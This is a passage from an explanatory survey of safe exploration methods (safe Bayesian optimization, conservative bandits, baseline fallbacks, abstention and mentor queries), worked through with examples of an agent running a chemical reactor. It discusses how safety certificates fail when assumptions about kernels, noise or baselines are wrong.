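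Their algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around past experiments, so roughness far away doesn't hold back exploration nearby. This makes the search faster, but each region still includes untried experiments. If the function behaves differently there, a local estimate can be as wrong as a global one.

### When the kernel is wrong

The formula for β also assumes that the unknown function belongs to the set of functions that the kernel can build. This assumption can fail even for popular kernels, which can approximate almost any continuous function. The theorem needs the function itself to be in the set, and a close approximation isn't enough.

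The length scale matters because it determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long, which makes distant experiments look more alike than they are. The violation rate was far above the permitted 1%, even though the algorithm used the valid formula. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function, which can't both be right. A length scale that was too short mainly made the search less effective. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

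Programs often adjust the kernel's length scale during a run to fit the data better. This is sensible in ordinary optimization, but in safe optimization it also changes the safety rule, and the theory for doing so is still at an early stage. If the first few results come from a region where the outcome changes slowly, the program may choose a long length scale and certify experiments much too far from those already run. LoSBO avoids this danger because its certificates don't use the kernel.

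Research agents may now choose the kernel themselves. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (Yu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that write and run their own optimization programs. Yu, Roy and colleagues warn that a general coding agent tends to write the most common code, such as a standard squared-exponential kernel, even when the task description contains information that should change it. Their system splits the work into stages and checks each part, for example that the kernel produces a valid matrix.

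Such checks catch errors in the program, but a valid kernel can still be wrong for the reactor. Yu and colleagues show that a mismatch between the model and the available knowledge adds a term to the regret bound. They don't study safety, where the same mismatch could lead to an unsafe experiment being certified as safe.

### When the noise is larger than assumed

The formula assumes that measurement errors average zero given everything that came before, and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Statisticians call such noise "R-sub-Gaussian". A gauge that usually reads within 0.1 bar but occasionally jumps by 3 bar breaks this assumption, and so does one that always reads 0.5 bar too high. Noise that grows with temperature is acceptable only if R is large enough for the worst case.

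*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces R with a limit based on samples of the noise. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many examples of measurement error and uses the largest as the limit for that trial. This works for noise with frequent large errors and for noise that varies between experiments. The method still requires the RKHS norm and a way to sample the noise, perhaps by connecting the gauge to a known pressure.

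The number of samples depends on ν, the chance that the next error exceeds the limit, and κ, the chance that the samples were so unrepresentative that the true risk is higher than ν. If the agent measures both yield and margin, and ν and κ are both 0.01, it needs about 720 samples before the first trial. But ν applies to each trial separately, so over 100 trials at least one error will probably exceed its limit. One large error doesn't necessarily invalidate the bounds, because they depend on the combined size of all the errors, but a careful builder would still choose a much smaller ν. With ν = 0.0001, the agent needs about 72,000 samples before the first trial.

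This approach can also give wide bounds, because it allows for the possibility that every past error was as large as its limit. If each limit is 0.3 bar and the model's noise variance is 0.01, the noise can increase β by as much as 15 after 25 trials. When the noise is close to normally distributed, the ordinary formula will usually give narrower bounds.

### A reactor certificate that fails

In the earlier run, the reactor agent tested 60, 75 and 83 °C and measured margins of 3.3, 1.9 and 1.1 bar. Assuming that the margin changes by at most 0.2 bar per degree and that the gauge is off by at most 0.3 bar, it certified temperatures up to 87 °C.

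Now suppose a second reaction starts at 84 °C and produces gas. Above that temperature, the margin falls by 1 bar per degree instead of 0.1. For simplicity, suppose all the gauge readings are exact, although the agent doesn't know this.

| Temperature | Lowest margin the agent thinks possible | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 83 °C | 0.8 bar | 1.1 bar |
| 84 °C | 0.6 bar | 1.0 bar |
| 85 °C | 0.4 bar | 0.0 bar |
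| 86 °C | 0.2 bar | −1.0 bar |
| 87 °C | 0.0 bar | −2.0 bar |

The agent runs the batch at 87 °C with a valid proof that it is safe, but the pressure goes 2 bar over the limit. The proof relied on L = 0.2, and here L should have been 1.

The agent could not have detected the problem from the three readings, which lie almost on a straight line with a slope of about 0.1 bar per degree, half of what L allows. Repeating those batches would have made matters worse, because an agent that knew the margin at 83 °C was exactly 1.1 bar would have dropped the allowance for gauge error and certified temperatures up to 88.5 °C. Checking the model's predictions against its past results would have reassured the agent, because all those results come from below 84 °C. A smaller δ would have changed nothing, since this certificate doesn't use δ.

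Estimating the norm from these readings would not have revealed the problem either. With the kernel exp(−d²/200), the smoothest curve through the three readings has a norm of 3.4, which is consistent with the assumption that B = 5. But any curve through the true margins at 83, 84 and 85 °C has a norm of at least 52. With B = 52, the agent could have used that batch to move only about 0.15 degrees beyond 83 °C, so a valid bound would have nearly stopped exploration.

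Smaller steps could have exposed the error in time. Suppose the agent may never go more than two degrees above its hottest batch, even if its certificate allows more. It would then run 85 °C next and measure a margin of 0.0 bar. Even if both readings were off by 0.3 bar in the worst direction, the margin has fallen by at least 0.5 bar in two degrees, or 0.25 bar per degree, so L = 0.2 must be too low. But the agent learns this only at the pressure limit, and a steeper fall would have taken it past the limit. The cap also slows exploration where the certificate was right.

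Watching the pressure as the batch heats up could give an earlier warning if the pressure responds quickly to temperature. The agent could extend the old trend and stop heating if the pressure rises more than 0.6 bar above it, which is the most that two gauge errors can explain. In this reactor, that would happen at about 84.7 °C, with 0.3 bar of margin left. The cooling must then stop the second reaction before it uses up that margin. If the gas appears only after the whole batch has reached 87 °C, this check comes too late.

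Other measurements might reveal the second reaction before it affects the pressure. Traces of a new by-product at 83 °C, or a small unexplained release of heat, would be a reason to stop even if every pressure reading looked normal. The agent can use these signs only if someone has installed the necessary sensors and told it which readings are unusual.

Wenzel and colleagues describe another possible sign. If the function doesn't belong to the kernel's set, the calculated norm keeps growing as the agent adds measurements, instead of levelling off. In the reactor, the agent would see this growth only after measuring above 84 °C. Such growth is a good reason to distrust a kernel in a simulation, where the agent can sample everywhere, but it gives little protection at the edge of a safe set.

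Once a reading contradicts L, the agent should stop using every certificate that depended on it, including those for temperatures it hasn't tried yet. Batches it has already run safely are still good evidence for the same conditions. Raising L just enough to fit the new reading would repeat the original mistake, because there may be a steeper stretch further on. If other agents are running similar reactors with the same L, they also need to stop expanding the range of conditions they try, even if their readings still look normal.

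## Using an accepted procedure as a fallback

The reactor agent ran an unsafe batch because it trusted a wrong assumption about temperatures nobody had tried, but it had a procedure that people had used for years. A baseline like this can protect the agent in two ways. If good results can make up for losses, the baseline can keep total output high enough to offset some bad experiments. It can also serve as a safe starting point for small, gradual changes, which suits harms that must stay within a limit in every trial.

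### Saving up for a trial

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced an algorithm called Conservative UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"). It keeps the agent's total performance above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline alone would have achieved. In each round t, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates confidence bounds on the average reward of every option and proposes the option with the highest upper bound.
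2. It adds up its past rewards as pessimistically as the data allow. Each baseline run counts at its known value f(x_b), and every other trial counts at the current lower bound for that option.
3. It adds the lower bound for the proposed option.
4. If the total is at least (1 − α) · t · f(x_b), it runs the proposed option. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold throughout the run, which keeps the agent above the required total in every round. The total is based on the options' average rewards, so a batch that does badly only because of bad luck doesn't count as a violation.

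With a 60% baseline yield and α = 0.1, each baseline batch yields 6 percentage points more than the required 54%. After nine baseline batches, the agent can run one at an untested 90 °C, because the average over all ten would still be 54% even if that batch yielded nothing. If yields vary by about 5 points between batches, δ is 0.01, and 90 °C is the only alternative, then one trial narrows the bounds on the yield at 90 °C to 15 points on either side of the result.

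If that trial yields 40%, the upper bound is 55%, which is below the baseline's 60%, so the agent never tries 90 °C again. If it yields 70%, the bounds are 55% and 85%. The agent then prefers 90 °C, and because even the lower bound is above 54%, further batches there add credit instead of using it up.

Wu and colleagues compare this with the usual practice at internet companies of testing a new option on a small, fixed share of visitors. Testing on 10% of visitors also keeps the total reward above 90% of the baseline's, if rewards are never negative. But the share stays at 10% until somebody ends the test, even when the new option is clearly better.

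### How bad one trial can be

Nine baseline batches were enough because a yield can't be negative. Conservative UCB relies on a known minimum like this and replaces any lower bound below 0 with 0. Without a minimum, the lower bound for an untested option would be minus infinity, and the agent could never test it.

Suppose the baseline's reward is 1 and the worst possible result of a new trial is r. After n baseline runs, the agent can afford the trial if

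n + r ≥ (1 − α)(n + 1), which means n ≥ (1 − α − r)/α.

| Worst possible result | Baseline runs needed when α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| −1 | 19 |
| −20 | 209 |
| −1,000 | 10,009 |
| No known floor | No number is enough |

If the worst possible harm is unknown, the agent must either stay with the baseline forever or rely on someone's guess at it. Suppose the guessed worst return is −20, but a trial after 209 baseline runs returns −500. The agent then needs another 4,800 baseline runs to get back above the required total. These bandit models assume that the baseline is always available, but an agent that has destroyed its reactor can't run the baseline to make up the loss.

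A regularity assumption can provide a floor on the reward near the baseline. If the baseline reward is 1 and the reward changes by at most 1 per degree, a trial two degrees away can't return less than −1, and 19 baseline runs are enough to allow it. The floor then depends on the assumed maximum rate of change, the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose.

An agent can also accumulate too much credit. After 1,000 baseline runs, it has enough credit for a single trial that returns −99.1, so a long safe record permits a much larger accident. The builder could prevent this by capping the credit an agent can save.

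### What caution costs

The simplest way to satisfy the limit is to run the baseline until the credit covers the most an ordinary learning algorithm could lose. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. If the ordinary algorithm could lose the equivalent of 50 full batches, a reactor with a 60% baseline yield and α = 0.1 would have to run about 833 baseline batches (50/(0.1 × 0.6)) before its first experiment.

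Conservative UCB mixes baseline runs with experiments, so it can start much sooner. With K alternatives, n rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(α f(x_b)),

where L grows with the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual cost of learning without a limit. The second is the extra cost of caution, and it doubles when α is halved. The extra cost is smaller if the baseline is already close to the best option, because running it then loses little.

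No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some set of rewards, expected regret must be at least the larger of

√(Kn)/7.2 and K/(51.5 α f(x_b)).

With ten alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a baseline reward of 0.5, the reward lost to learning is at least 44. The term for caution is only 4 when α = 0.1 and 39 when α = 0.01, so it exceeds the learning term only when α is below about 0.009. The lower bound applies even if the agent only has to meet the limit at the end of the run.

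In one simulation, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the ordinary algorithm. The theorem's upper bound is too loose to predict this. With the simplest confidence bounds and 10,000 rounds, it allows a regret of more than 20,000, although running only the baseline would give a regret of 1,000.

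Much of the regret that the limit adds in practice comes from pessimistic estimates of whether the agent satisfies it. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which an agent that could check this exactly had almost the same regret as an agent with no limit. The version that relied on confidence bounds had much higher regret.

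Their own algorithm estimates past performance from the total reward received, which is often more precise because random errors partly cancel. If yields vary independently by 5 points per batch, the total over 100 batches varies by about 50 points, whereas assuming the same 5-point error in every batch would give 500. When the agent's preferred option fails the safety check, the algorithm also looks for another promising option that passes before falling back on the baseline. These changes improved results on synthetic and real data, though the proven bound on regret is of the same order as before.

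Garcelon and colleagues also consider checking the total only at set times, such as every few days. The limit reduces performance less when checks are less frequent. Periodic checks are reasonable for a company that watches its revenue, but they would do little to prevent an accident between checks.

### Baselines that depend on the conditions

A baseline can be a rule instead of a single setting. Operators might use one temperature for pure feedstock and another for a cheaper grade. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to such cases by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of known features of the action and the conditions.

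The agent doesn't know the weights, but its data rule out many combinations of them. Before each trial, it finds the remaining combination that would give the worst total result for its past experiments and the proposed one. It runs the trial only if that total, plus the results of its baseline runs, would still satisfy the limit. A result with one feedstock can therefore help justify a trial with another.

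The agent returns to the baseline only a limited number of times, however long the run, so the performance lost to caution stays bounded. That loss can grow as fast as 1/α² as α shrinks. In Conservative UCB's bound, the corresponding loss grows slowly with the length of the run.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 options with four features each, using the tenth-best option as the baseline. Their algorithm never broke the limit in the first 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary algorithm broke it in many of those rounds, especially when α was small. The simulated rewards were weighted sums of the features, as the algorithm assumes. In a reactor, an important impurity missing from the feature list could make the pessimistic total too high.

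### Experiments that change what happens next

Conservative bandit algorithms assume that a trial doesn't affect later ones. If an experiment leaves a coating on the reactor wall, the next baseline batch may yield less than usual, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild credit. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues study this problem in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An action can look safe now but lead to a state from which even the baseline performs badly.

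They first consider requiring that the agent's actual rewards never fall too far below the baseline's. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) can earn low rewards by chance. They instead apply the requirement to the expected total reward of the policies the agent has run.

Their proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, which here means that any policy eventually gets from any state to any other. In such an environment, the coating always comes off eventually and nothing is ever destroyed, so the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible harm. Even with this assumption, the time spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the length of the run. The bound also depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another.

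The problem is much easier if the work consists of episodes of fixed length that start from the same state. The number of baseline episodes then grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. Cleaning the reactor after every batch might make this setup realistic, if the cleaning works.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the version without resets on a simulated stockroom, where the task was to choose how much to order each month. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. Their algorithm never broke the limit in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, whereas the ordinary version often did when the limit was tight.

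### Keeping each episode within the limit

If every episode has its own limit, the agent can't offset a bad episode with good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to learn to walk without damaging itself.

Their algorithm, StepMix, starts each episode with the baseline and switches to a new policy partway through. It chooses the switching point as follows:

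1. It finds the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates.
2. For every possible switching point, it calculates a lower bound on the expected reward for the whole episode.
3. It picks the earliest switching point whose lower bound meets the limit.
4. It mixes this policy with the one that switches a step earlier, so that the lower bound of the mixture exactly equals the limit.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and must earn at least 50 points on average. Switching after six steps has a lower bound of 53, and switching after five has a lower bound of 47. The algorithm gives equal weight to the two policies, because the average of 53 and 47 is 50. If it has too little data to certify any of the policies, it runs the baseline for the whole episode.

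Here the slack, κ, is the difference between the baseline's expected reward and the limit. StepMix's regret has the same leading term as learning without a limit, plus a term that grows as 1/κ² when κ is small. In some earlier methods, the leading term itself is larger by a factor of 1/κ, which is much worse in a long run. In tests on small, randomly generated problems with three steps per episode, StepMix found the best policy without breaking the limit. An algorithm that wasn't required to respect the limit also found the best policy, but broke the limit in the early episodes.

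Like any limit on an expected value, this one allows individual episodes to fall below it. It protects the robot only if the reward accounts for damage and the required average leaves enough margin for unlucky episodes.

### Moving a short way from a safe action

An agent can often do better by trying an experiment partway between the baseline and a completely new one. This is possible when harm is linear in known features. Amani and colleagues' algorithm for this case first tries random actions from a starting set known to be safe, then expands the set as its estimates improve.

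Suppose the baseline raises the reactor's pressure by 3 bar and the limit is 4 bar, so the slack is 1 bar. A new recipe uses more heat and more catalyst, and under the agent's initial assumptions it could raise the pressure by as much as 8 bar. If the agent moves every setting a fraction q of the way from the baseline to the recipe, the pressure rises by at most 3 + 5q bar. The agent can therefore safely start with q = 0.2.

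The full recipe actually raises the pressure by 5 bar. The gauge can be off by 0.1 bar, but its readings in this example happen to be exact.

| Trial | Fraction of the way (q) | Measured rise | Highest plausible rise at the full recipe | Next safe fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.40 bar | 5.50 bar | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.80 bar | 5.25 bar | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 3.89 bar | 5.22 bar | 0.45 |

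The real limit is q = 0.5, but the agent stops at about 0.45 to allow for gauge error. It never runs the full recipe, which would exceed the pressure limit by 1 bar.

If the slack were only 0.5 bar, the first step and the resulting change in pressure would both be half as large, while the gauge error stayed the same. If the errors are random, the agent would then need about four times as many measurements to estimate the slope equally well. This is why the amount of data needed for learning can grow as 1/ξ², where ξ is the slack. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues showing that no safe algorithm can avoid such growth in the worst case.

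Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm runs the baseline until its uncertainty about the baseline's safety is at most half the slack. From then on, some mixture of the baseline and the best safe policy always passes the safety test, so the agent has something it can run. The number of these baseline rounds grows only logarithmically with the run's length. The agent then picks the most promising policy that passes, using extra optimism in its estimates when the slack is smaller.

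This allowance makes the main part of the regret proportional to 1/ξ, and nobody yet knows whether a better algorithm could remove that factor. Kitamura and colleagues extend the method to episodes with many steps and a limit on the expected total. They point out that a limit on every step can be too strict, because a drone can safely use a lot of power briefly if it doesn't drain its battery.

Kitamura and colleagues' limit applies to the average over a policy's random choices, so the agent could meet it by running the baseline four times out of five and the full recipe once, even though that one batch might reach 8 bar. Moving the settings a fifth of the way from the baseline to the full recipe would instead keep every batch within 4 bar, if harm is linear in the settings.

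*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an agent already knows a policy that stays within the safety limits with some margin, it can keep every policy it runs within them, even if it first has to estimate how close the known policy comes to the limits. If it doesn't know such a policy, it has to look for one and may break the limits while it does. The total violation then stays below a constant however long the agent runs, which is acceptable when a violation wastes materials but not when it can burst a vessel.

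### When results vary between trials

Conservative UCB, StepMix and Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm all limit averages. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the actual harm in each trial, and their method doesn't need an accepted procedure. It requires a setting that can be turned down, such as the dose of a drug. Turning it down must reduce both the average harm and its variation, and the lowest value must cause no harm.

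In a simple case where the side effect is proportional to the dose, the largest permitted dose, as a fraction of a full one, is

τ / (m + v√(2 ln(1/δ))),

where τ is the limit, m is the highest plausible average side effect at a full dose and v measures its variation. Suppose τ = 1, v = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and, before any data, m = 3. The first patient can receive 1/(3 + 1.5), or 22% of a full dose. If later results show that m is really 0.5, the permitted dose rises to 50%.

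A limit on only the average severity of side effects would allow a full dose. If severity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of patients would then exceed the limit. More data about the average can't remove this risk, since it comes from differences between patients.

The regret grows with the square root of the number of trials, as it does without a safety limit, but the limit adds a factor that grows as τ shrinks. This regret compares the agent with one that knows the true averages but must obey the same limit, so it leaves out the benefit that patients lose because of the limit.

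The method has two failure probabilities. One is δ, which applies to each trial separately, and the other is the chance that the estimates of the averages are wrong.

Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the algorithm with data from ageing batteries, treating current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and then treated that model as the truth. The test shows the algorithm can handle more than 2,000 features, but it can't show whether a linear model predicts battery temperatures well enough to keep anyone safe.

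### Exploring without a model of harm

Some systems, such as a language model that learns from people's judgments of its answers, have too many adjustable parts for anyone to write down the features that cause harm. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train such a language model without first building a model of what people consider helpful or harmful.

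Their algorithm tries slightly altered versions of the language model and moves towards those whose answers people prefer. The altered versions are experiments too, so the safety limits apply to them as well. Each round works like this:

1. Judges say whether the current version's answers are acceptable. The algorithm uses this to calculate a lower bound on the version's safety margin.
2. Judges compare its answers with those of the altered versions. These comparisons show which changes make the answers more helpful and which make them more harmful.
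3. The algorithm combines helpfulness with a penalty that grows without limit as the safety margin approaches zero.
4. It moves in the best direction, but never far enough to use up more than half of any remaining margin.

Training has to start from a version that is within the limits by a known margin. Under further assumptions about how smoothly behaviour changes and how judges choose, every version, including the altered ones, stays within the limits with high probability.

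Chen and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but let the algorithm adjust only eight extra parameters that they had added. Other AI models simulated the human judges. Over 300 rounds, the average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no version went over the limit. A competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions were over the limit. In this test, staying within the limit therefore meant giving up more than a third of the improvement that the competing method achieved.

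Scaling this up would require many more human judgments. Halving the permitted error can require up to 256 times as many, and doubling the number of adjustable parameters can multiply another part of the total by 32. The limits apply to the average harmfulness of a version's answers, so a version that passes can still give a dangerous answer.

### When the fallback stops being safe

One objection to all these methods is that the baseline may itself do harm. People often accept a procedure because it is familiar, and may never have measured some of its effects. If the standard process leaks a little solvent in every batch, an agent allowed to do 10% worse than the baseline may leak even more. The agent therefore needs an absolute limit on harm, based on direct measurements of that harm, as well as a limit relative to the baseline.

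A baseline can also become unsafe after years of safe use. Suppose a deposit forms on the reactor wall and the baseline now raises the pressure by 3.6 bar instead of 3. The baseline is still within the 4 bar limit, but an experiment at q = 0.45, which the agent certified when the baseline left more slack, would now reach 4.5 bar.

The agent may not detect a change in the baseline's performance. Kazerouni and colleagues' simpler algorithm assumes this performance is known and learns nothing from baseline runs. If the true yield falls from 60% to 50%, after 100 baseline batches the algorithm will count 600 percentage points of credit, but the real total will be 400 points below the original minimum. In one version of their problem, Wu and colleagues let the alternatives' rewards change in any way, but they still assume that the baseline's reward stays fixed.

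Both papers also have versions that estimate the baseline's performance during the run, which in theory makes them perform only slightly worse. These versions still assume that the underlying rewards follow a fixed rule. If the agent averages 1,000 old baseline results with 20 new ones, the average will barely reflect a recent change.

Li and colleagues show that StepMix can also learn its baseline from records of an existing procedure. Learning it this way uses half of the slack, because the agent can't be sure it has learned the procedure correctly. The number of recorded episodes needed grows as 1/κ², and Li and colleagues used 5,000 to 8,000 even for small test problems. The records must also come from the same environment, so data from before the deposit formed would not be enough.

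*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) allows the losses of every option to change over time, including those the baseline uses. Its algorithm, DUET, divides its choices between the baseline and a learning algorithm. DUET gives the learner more weight when the baseline is falling behind on estimated losses, and starts again with less weight on the learner when the learner does badly. DUET's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time.

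This protects the agent from doing much worse than the baseline, however dangerous the baseline becomes. DUET also needs a baseline that sometimes uses each available component, such as each road in a network. Otherwise, staying so close to the baseline can prevent the agent from learning which option is best. But such a baseline is a poor safeguard if one of the components is dangerous.

A simple precaution is to keep testing the baseline during exploration and give recent results the most weight. If the pressure has a standard deviation of about 0.5 bar between batches, the average of 16 baseline runs has a standard error of about 0.13 bar, so an increase of 0.6 bar would stand out. With only four runs, the standard error would be 0.25 bar and the evidence much weaker. Baseline runs may therefore be worth continuing even after the agent has found a better procedure.

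If the baseline's slack has shrunk, the agent should recalculate every certificate that relied on it before running another experiment. If the baseline no longer meets the limit, the agent needs another fallback. Stopping is the obvious choice between batches, but it can be dangerous during a reaction, because switching off the stirrer or coolant may let heat build up. People therefore also need to test the shutdown procedure from the states where the agent might have to use it.

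## Abstaining or asking for help when harm cannot be undone

A baseline or a tested shutdown procedure gives the agent a harmless option, but the agent still has to decide when to use it. If a mistake can't be undone, the agent must decide before it acts, based on what it can observe. It can then abstain or ask a mentor what to do.

### Acting only in familiar situations

Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm for deciding when to run an existing procedure and when to abstain. Suppose the reactor agent has a good recipe for its usual feedstock, but the amount of an impurity varies between deliveries. Let x be the difference from the usual impurity level. Abstaining means sending the delivery back, which earns a reward of 0, while a full batch of product earns 1. The reward changes by at most L per unit of x.

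For a planned run of T rounds with n inputs, the agent does the following:

1. It marks out a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and divides it into small boxes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a new situation lies outside the region, it abstains.
3. If the situation lies inside, it takes the average reward from earlier rounds in the same box, then adds one allowance for noise and another for how much the reward can vary within the box.
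4. If the total is below zero, it abstains in that box from then on. Otherwise, it runs the recipe and updates the average.

Inside the region, the agent is optimistic, meaning it keeps running the recipe until the data show that it does harm there. This is acceptable because the limit L caps how bad any one mistake can be.

With T = 10,000, the region extends 9.2 units in each direction. If the agent measures impurity in tenths of a percentage point and L is 0.5, the loss from any delivery in the region is at most about 4.6 batches. If it uses whole percentage points instead, L becomes 5 but the region still extends 9.2 units, so the loss from one delivery can reach about 46 batches. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns what happens as T grows. For a real reactor, it would be better to set the radius by dividing the largest loss the plant can absorb by L.

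The expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise level. The first term is the cost of learning where the recipe works. The second is the cost of abstaining outside the region when the recipe would in fact have worked. If the chance of a distance of R or more is 1/R, the agent abstains for this reason in about 7% of a million rounds.

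More inputs make learning much slower. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the first term averages 1% of a full reward per round over a million rounds with one input, and 32% with ten. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. With the logarithms included, one input and every constant set to 1, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. The bound shows that cautious learning eventually works, but it gives little information about how well it works in a project of ordinary length.

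The algorithm did much better than this in simulations with one input and up to 500,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut compared it with always acting, always abstaining and an ordinary optimistic algorithm. When the procedure worked everywhere, both learning algorithms did well and caution brought no benefit. Both also did well when the reward fell steadily with distance but inputs followed a normal distribution, because very unfamiliar inputs were rare. The ordinary algorithm failed badly only when the reward fell with distance and inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. The cautious algorithm still learned where to act in that case, and about 5% of inputs would fall outside its trusted region in a run of 500,000 rounds.

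These simulations satisfied the algorithm's assumptions exactly. A real builder would have to know L and the noise level, and the situations would have to be drawn independently from one distribution that never changes, which would not hold if a supplier changed its process. The algorithm also never enlarges its trusted region, even when the recipe works well up to the edge.

### Why asking too rarely is dangerous

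A mentor can warn the agent about a danger it has never encountered. The agent studied by Plaut and colleagues learns only from the mentor's actions and relies on local generalization, the assumption that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe minus the agent's own probability of doing so.

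Plaut and colleagues prove that asking a few questions and guessing the rest can be disastrous, even when each guess carries very little risk. In one example, all possible situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decided which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and slightly risky in the middle, with an average risk of 0.0025% when L = 1. The mentor knows the safe action everywhere, but the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

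Suppose the agent meets a million situations spread evenly along the line and asks 1,000 questions. It gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and gets about half of them wrong. The risks add up to 450,000 × 0.0025%, or 11.25. This gives the agent about a 1 in 77,000 (e^−11.25) chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

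The same construction works for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run. The number of sections can always be set high enough that most get no answer, but low enough that the agent visits each one many times. As the run gets longer, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

This mentor cannot be learned from because its policy has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "dilute the feedstock if the impurity exceeds c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule dilutes the cleaner of two deliveries but not the dirtier one.

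A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also spread out, so that they can't keep falling exactly where the mentor's answer changes. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the dilution rules.

Under either condition, the extra chance of catastrophe falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the planned length of the run. The agent uses stricter settings when it expects a longer run, but within a run it isn't necessarily safer in the thousandth round than in the first.

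### When to ask

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues separate the decision to ask from the method of learning. Any suitable learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent then checks whether the situation is familiar enough to trust the proposal. The threshold is

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

The agent looks through the situations in which it previously asked the mentor for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the one most similar to the current one where the mentor chose the proposed action. If that situation is more than ε away from the current one, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), so that the learning algorithm gets corrections in situations that look familiar.

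With one input and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.01 and the agent asks at random in 10% of rounds. Suppose the impurity level runs from 0 to 1, and the mentor has chosen the standard recipe at 0.300 and dilution at 0.420. A delivery arrives at 0.306. If the learning algorithm proposes the standard recipe, the agent goes ahead, because the mentor chose that recipe only 0.006 away. If it proposes dilution, the agent asks, because the nearest answer in favor of dilution is 0.114 away. The closer answer at 0.300 does not count here because it supports a different action.

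If the agent takes a wrong action in a familiar situation, local generalization limits the extra risk to Lε. With L = 0.01, that is 0.01% per mistake, so 80 mistakes would add at most 0.8% over the run. The proof likewise multiplies the number of mistakes, which learning keeps low, by the extra risk per mistake, which asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps small.

Extra inputs weaken this method too. With six inputs and the same 10,000 rounds, the threshold rises to 0.27 and the agent asks at random in 52% of rounds.

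Whether the agent asks for help when it should depends on how it measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. The two usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped for spots over 3 mm, a measure based only on size would wrongly treat them as alike. The agent doesn't need to understand the right representation, but it needs exact distances under it. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If a technician changes the solvent and the agent's inputs don't include it, the new situation can look identical to an old one, and the agent won't ask for help.

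Avoiding catastrophe doesn't by itself make an agent useful. Plaut and colleagues therefore prove that their agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. They split the lost reward into the part from taking worse actions than the mentor in the same situations and the part from ending up in worse situations. Local generalization limits both parts, provided that it also applies to the probabilities of what happens next. The total loss and the number of questions the agent asks then both grow more slowly than the length of the run.

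### Exploring through a mentor

Another group of methods uses hypotheses about how the world works instead of distances. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and revises it as data arrive to get a new probability, called the posterior.

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent with guaranteed long-run optimality can never stop exploring. No matter how often a course of action has failed, everything the agent has seen is still consistent with a world in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever.

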